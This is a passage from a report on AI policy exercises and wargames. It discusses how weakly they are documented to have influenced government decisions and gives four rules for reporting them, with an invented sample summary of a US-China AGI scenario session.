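The published accounts of AI exercises from RAND, CIGI, CSIS and the European organisers record requests, recommendations and reactions, but no government plan, budget, office or law that resulted from an exercise. Officials at the UK health department worked with the 2030 scenarios, but the case study names no policy that changed. After the CSIS game, Representative McCaul called for an American lead, but only in a statement.

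The exercises may still have influenced policy in ways that were not documented. The planning games that Jake Sullivan described are classified, and an official who remembers a session while drafting a policy may never mention it. But these accounts contain no public example that a sponsor could cite to justify the cost of an AI exercise by its effect on policy.

Timing alone does not show that an exercise influenced a decision. Appleget and colleagues describe RAND games in 2014 and 2015 in which Russia quickly overran the Baltic states. RAND estimated that a force able to deter such an attack would cost $2.7 billion a year. Within weeks of its report, the US defence secretary requested $3.4 billion for the defence of Europe, and Appleget and colleagues conclude that the games "certainly helped inspire" a major step. They may well have, since officials could have heard the results before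 publication. But governments prepare budgets over months, the money expanded an existing programme, and the Baltic states were already pressing for more help.

A convincing case that an exercise led to a policy measure would include a plan from before the exercise that lacked the measure, a decision paper that cites the exercise, and some reason to think other events would not have produced the same decision. A sponsor can create much of this record by asking a named official to answer each recommendation within three months. The official can accept it, reject it or say that work had already begun, and explain the answer in a sentence.

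The sponsor should not judge organisers by how many recommendations the government accepts, because that would reward them for persuading players. A ministry that rejects a bad recommendation has still made good use of the exercise.

### What the report should say

Some older reports make it fairly easy to check a summary against the record. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* includes a short analysis, the script of a video summary, a transcript of the senior officials' discussion and documents from the game. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* has a commentary, a transcript of the senior critique and extracts from the other participants' critique. A report on an AI exercise rarely needs three volumes, but it should follow four rules.

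1. State the assumptions on the first page. These include the definition of AGI, the facts the writers invented and any events that players could not prevent. A reader of Dark Winter's results needs to know that the writers set the number of vaccine doses.
2. Separate participants' views from findings. "Nine of 12 players thought China was close to AGI" describes the room. "The ministry has nobody who can test a leading model" is a finding if someone has checked it outside the exercise.
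3. Record minority views with their reasons, and let dissenters approve the wording. One player may have noticed something the other 11 missed.
4. Say what the exercise cannot support. Van Riper's report does this point by point, with a judgement after each fault of how much it affected the assessment. For example, the US side fired 117 interceptors of a type of which only 50 could have existed, and the report warns that "absolutely no conclusions" should follow from the success of its missile defences.

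For a session of Two Moonshots with 12 players, an invented summary might read:

> We invented China's programme, its 12-month deadline and the US company's claim to have reached AGI. Five of the 12 players were serving officials. Seven players favoured funding the company, three wanted to test its system first, and two wanted talks with China. One of those two argued that funding would confirm China's fears and make a later agreement harder. After the session we asked three agencies whether they could test a company's claim to have reached AGI within a month, and none could. The exercise does not show how close China is to AGI, how it would respond to American funding, or what officials in general would advise.

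This takes less than a page, so staff don't need to leave out the limits when they brief a minister. If a dissenter wants to write a longer note, the organiser should release it on the same day as the main report and to the same readers.
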